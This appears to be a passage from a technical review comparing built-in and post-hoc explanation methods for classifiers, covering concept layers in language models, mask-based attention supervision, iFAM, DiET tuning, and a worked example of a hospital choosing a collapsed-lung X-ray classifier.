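The best evidence on how the cost changes with scale comes from Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs. They inserted a concept layer just before the output layer of a language model. The layer writes the model's features at each position as a sum:

features = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

The known concepts are more than 33,000 topics that an automatic system labelled in the training text. The model learns about three times as many unknown concepts on its own, which have no names. Because the output layer is linear, the score of every possible word is exactly the sum of contributions from the three terms.

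To measure how much this layer harms performance, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without it, over a thousandfold range of compute. The lowest loss a model can reach falls roughly as a power of the compute used to train it. For models that predict the next word, the exponent was −0.060 without the layer and −0.070 with it, so ten times more compute cut the loss by 13% without the layer and 15% with it. For models that fill in hidden words, the cuts were 11% without the layer and 15% with it. Madsen and colleagues describe the change in the exponents as a small, fixed offset for each type of model, and conclude that the harm does not grow with scale.

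The steeper decline doesn't mean that models with concepts will eventually overtake the others. The concept layer made up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model, but only 4% in an 8-billion-parameter one. It therefore handicapped the smallest models more than the larger ones, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge.

Their largest model, Steerling-8B, averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. That is roughly 10% below the average of about 58% for six open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times more compute. After training to follow instructions, it fell further behind, scoring 33.6% on another set of benchmarks against about 45% for five such models. Madsen and colleagues did not train an 8-billion-parameter model without the concept layer on the same data, so nobody can tell how much of either gap comes from the layer and how much from less training.

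One reason the layer lowers performance only slightly may be that it restricts the model very little. The remainder is whatever the concepts fail to capture, so the three terms always add up to the original features. Only the training losses and the random removal of the remainder during training push the model to use the concepts. Leaving the remainder out entirely reduced performance so much that the team kept it. By the team's measure, the concepts account for about 88% of the output, but this share includes the unknown concepts.

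Training a model with some words hidden makes removing a word a valid test, but it also reduced performance. In a short training run that hid about 80% of the words, the model scored 28.0% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 41.6% when the share of hidden words varied evenly between none and all. Developers who train an X-ray classifier on images with hidden regions may see a similar drop in performance.

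All these results concern a concept layer in a language model. They are good evidence against the claim that the drawbacks of built-in structure must grow with model size, but they do not measure the effect of an attention loss in a classifier. Such a loss adds few or no parameters but can steer the classifier away from evidence it would otherwise use. Even for concept layers, the 4% figure does not apply to classifiers, because it depends on the number of concepts and the size of the model. In a common vision transformer with 86 million parameters, one vector of 768 numbers for each of the Concept Transformer's 108 bird concepts would add only about 0.1%.

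### Labels for the evidence

Some built-in designs, including iFAM and INTR, need only class labels. An attention loss that rewards agreement with marked evidence also needs the marks, and people used to have to outline each object by hand. Hundal and colleagues note that this is now much easier with SAM 3, a 2025 model from Meta that outlines objects automatically in response to a prompt. *Learning to Look* (2025) describes a method that needs no outlines. It gives a vision-language model a prompt such as "a photo of a digit" and uses the resulting heatmap as the target.

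Masks that take little effort to make can do more harm than good if they mark the wrong parts of an image. In *From Attribution to Action*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on four sets of photographs and rewarded them for producing Grad-CAM maps that matched different targets. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Target for the map | VOC2007 | LabelMe | Caltech101 | SUN09 |
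|---|---|---|---|---|
| No target | 85.61 | 80.31 | 99.95 | 81.76 |
| Masks from the original SAM | 85.51 | 77.66 | 99.80 | 79.70 |
| Brightness of the image | 86.90 | 78.79 | 99.86 | 80.13 |
| Learned masks | 86.91 | 80.23 | 99.98 | 82.54 |

Accuracy was lower with SAM's masks as the target than with no target on all four datasets, although Hong and colleagues write that the masks improved performance. Rewarding heat on bright pixels, which need not belong to the object, worked better than SAM's masks every time. The original SAM, from 2023, outlined regions regardless of which ones mattered for the task, and Hong and colleagues found that its masks were often irrelevant, fragmented or nearly empty. Naming the object in a prompt should prevent some of these errors.

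The learned masks come from a second network, which trains alongside the classifier. Apart from penalties on large or ragged masks, its loss is

mask loss = (1 − [p(region only) − p(rest only)])²

where p is the classifier's probability for the correct class. The loss is low if the classifier is confident when it receives the selected region and unsure when it receives the rest. This requires no marks, but a shortcut would satisfy it as well as real evidence. When the team tested the classifiers on a different set of photographs from the one used in training, the learned masks beat ordinary training in 8 of 12 cases.

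Marking the relevant regions in medical images is still difficult, since outlining a collapsed lung takes more expertise than outlining a dog. But a few marked images may be enough. In Li and colleagues' experiment with boats and water, masks for only nine images helped. *Spatial Attention Supervision for Defect Localization* (2026) cautions that the evidence for training with partial masks comes from benchmarks of natural images.

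### Training and running time

iFAM runs two networks on every image, which Aniraj and colleagues call its main limitation. They estimate that a standard transformer needs about 17.5 billion operations for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. If the selector keeps 30% of the patches, the second network adds 5.3 billion, or about 30%. This assumes that the program drops the hidden patches before the second pass. If it only masks them, as in training, the cost roughly doubles.

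Without such savings, iFAM processed 43 images per second at 518 by 518 pixels on a single graphics card. At this speed, a hospital could process 1,000 X-rays in less than half a minute, so the second pass would hardly matter there. It could matter on a phone or for live video. Training iFAM on chest X-rays of the same size took about five hours on eight larger cards.

Post-hoc explanations also take time. Grad-CAM needs only one short backward pass, but occlusion with a 10 by 10 grid runs the classifier 101 times, and LIME and SHAP often need more runs than that. If users want an explanation of every prediction, iFAM's two passes take less time than occlusion. If they look at only one map in a thousand, a post-hoc method takes less time overall, because iFAM performs its extra pass for every image.

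### When a post-hoc method is preferable

A post-hoc method is the natural choice for a model already in use, because a retrained replacement cannot explain the old model's decisions. An organisation that bought its classifier may not have the weights or the training data, but it can still hide parts of an image and record how the score changes.

Researchers sometimes don't know what evidence a classifier should use. For example, if they want to find out which tissue features indicate a virus, an attention loss that favours the expected region could cause them to miss features elsewhere. They can instead apply a post-hoc method to an ordinary classifier, or use a built-in design that needs no annotated regions, and then test the features highlighted in the maps.

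Post-hoc methods are also the better choice for exploratory debugging, because the developer needs ideas more than guarantees. Trying several methods on a finished model takes little effort, and a misleading heatmap wastes only the time needed to test a wrong idea. The risk is that a developer reports an idea from a heatmap as a finding without testing it.

A post-hoc method may give a better map than a model's built-in attention, as layer-wise relevance propagation did in Hense and colleagues' tests on pathology slides.

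### Verifiability tuning

Verifiability tuning falls between built-in and post-hoc explanation. It fine-tunes a trained classifier so that hiding unimportant regions no longer disrupts its predictions. Users can then check an attribution by hiding everything it leaves out. Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, call their version distractor erasure tuning, or DiET.

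DiET starts with a copy of the original classifier and a mask for each training image that initially keeps every pixel. It then alternates between two steps:

- With the classifier fixed, it makes the masks smaller, as long as the classifier gives nearly the same probabilities for the masked image as for the full one. A plain colour close to the average of the dataset replaces the hidden pixels.
- With the masks fixed, it adjusts the classifier to reduce the following loss:

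tuning loss = |p(full) − p(masked)| + λ |p_original(full) − p(full)|

Suppose the original classifier gives a 90% probability of pneumonia, and the tuned copy gives 89% for the full X-ray and 86% for the masked one. Tuning doesn't require anyone to mark the evidence. It reduces the gap between the copy's 89% and 86%, which makes the masked image a better test. It also reduces the gap between the copy's 89% and the original's 90%, which keeps the copy close to the original.

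Bhalla and colleagues tested DiET on chest X-rays with a planted shortcut, a barely visible patch of noise in every image without pneumonia. The classifier relied on the patch completely, and its accuracy fell from 100% to 0% when they moved the patches to the pneumonia images. DiET's masks overlapped the patch by 82%, compared with 53% for the best gradient-based method and 0% for Grad-CAM. The tuned classifier gave the same answer as the original for every X-ray, and for at least 99.5% of the images in two other datasets.

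This result is impressive for a shortcut that people can hardly see, but the patch was small and was the only evidence the classifier used. Bhalla and colleagues prove that such masks find the right evidence only if the classifier is the best possible one and the image contains no redundant evidence. Medical images often contain redundant evidence. The method also requires the original model and all the training data, which the buyer of a commercial classifier may not have.

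The masks explain the tuned copy, and even near-perfect agreement with the original doesn't prove that both use the same evidence. The hospital can avoid this problem by using the copy for future predictions. DiET also preserves shortcuts, because it trains the copy to behave like the original. Tuning revealed the X-ray classifier's reliance on the noise patch but did not remove it.

### A hospital chooses an X-ray classifier

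Suppose a hospital wants software to flag collapsed lungs. A company offers an ordinary classifier with Grad-CAM maps, and the hospital's researchers propose to train iFAM. Either model could learn a shortcut, which is to detect the chest tubes that doctors use to treat the condition. Aniraj and colleagues report how well several models did on this task, overall and for the hardest group of patients, for whom the shortcut fails.

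| Model | Overall AUC | Hardest group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 0.909 | 0.455 |
| ResNet-50 with GEORGE | 0.920 | 0.634 |
| iFAM | 0.921 | 0.659 |
| iFAM after both corrections | 0.911 | 0.690 |
| Model trained with disease outlines | 0.933 | 0.820 |

GEORGE is a training method that gives more weight to groups of images on which a classifier does badly. The two corrections to iFAM remove the part over the centre of the chest and any patches that fit their part poorly.

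The models differ in more than their explanations, but a built-in explanation does not appear to be the only way to reduce reliance on the tubes. GEORGE brought an ordinary network close to iFAM, and disease outlines helped far more than either. If the hospital's radiologists have time to draw outlines, doing so may be more worthwhile than adopting a new architecture.

Whichever model it prefers, the hospital should require two checks:

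- Measure accuracy on its own X-rays, separately for patients with and without a tube. Patients without one matter most, because nobody may have noticed their collapsed lung yet.
- Erase the tube from some X-rays, paste one into others, and compare the change in the score with the effect of editing a similar area elsewhere.

For the company's classifier and its Grad-CAM maps, it should also check that:

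- the map changes when someone replaces the model's weights with random numbers;
- hiding the highlighted regions lowers the score more than hiding random regions of the same shape, preferably after the company has trained the classifier on images with hidden regions;
- occlusion points to roughly the same places, and an edited X-ray settles the cases where it doesn't.

iFAM needs different checks, because its map controls what the predictor receives:

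- With the selection held fixed, changing the rest of the X-ray must leave the score exactly as it was. iFAM should pass by design, while a model that masks deep features would probably fail.
- A separately trained classifier should usually reach the same answer from the selected regions. If it cannot, the selector and predictor may share a private code.
- Within the selected regions, the hospital still needs occlusion or another post-hoc method to find out which parts mattered.
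- An ordinary classifier trained on the same X-rays should not be clearly more accurate, either overall or for the hardest group.

If the company's classifier passes its checks, the hospital has little reason to replace it, and doctors can use the maps to review doubtful cases. If it fails the tests with the tubes, a better heatmap will not fix it, and the hospital will need a newly trained model. Training a new model is the main extra work a built-in design requires, so if the hospital has to do that anyway, iFAM becomes a reasonable candidate alongside an ordinary network trained with outlines. Neither kind of map can reveal a shortcut such as the overall contrast of one scanner's images, so the hospital should also test both models on X-rays from other scanners before it chooses.
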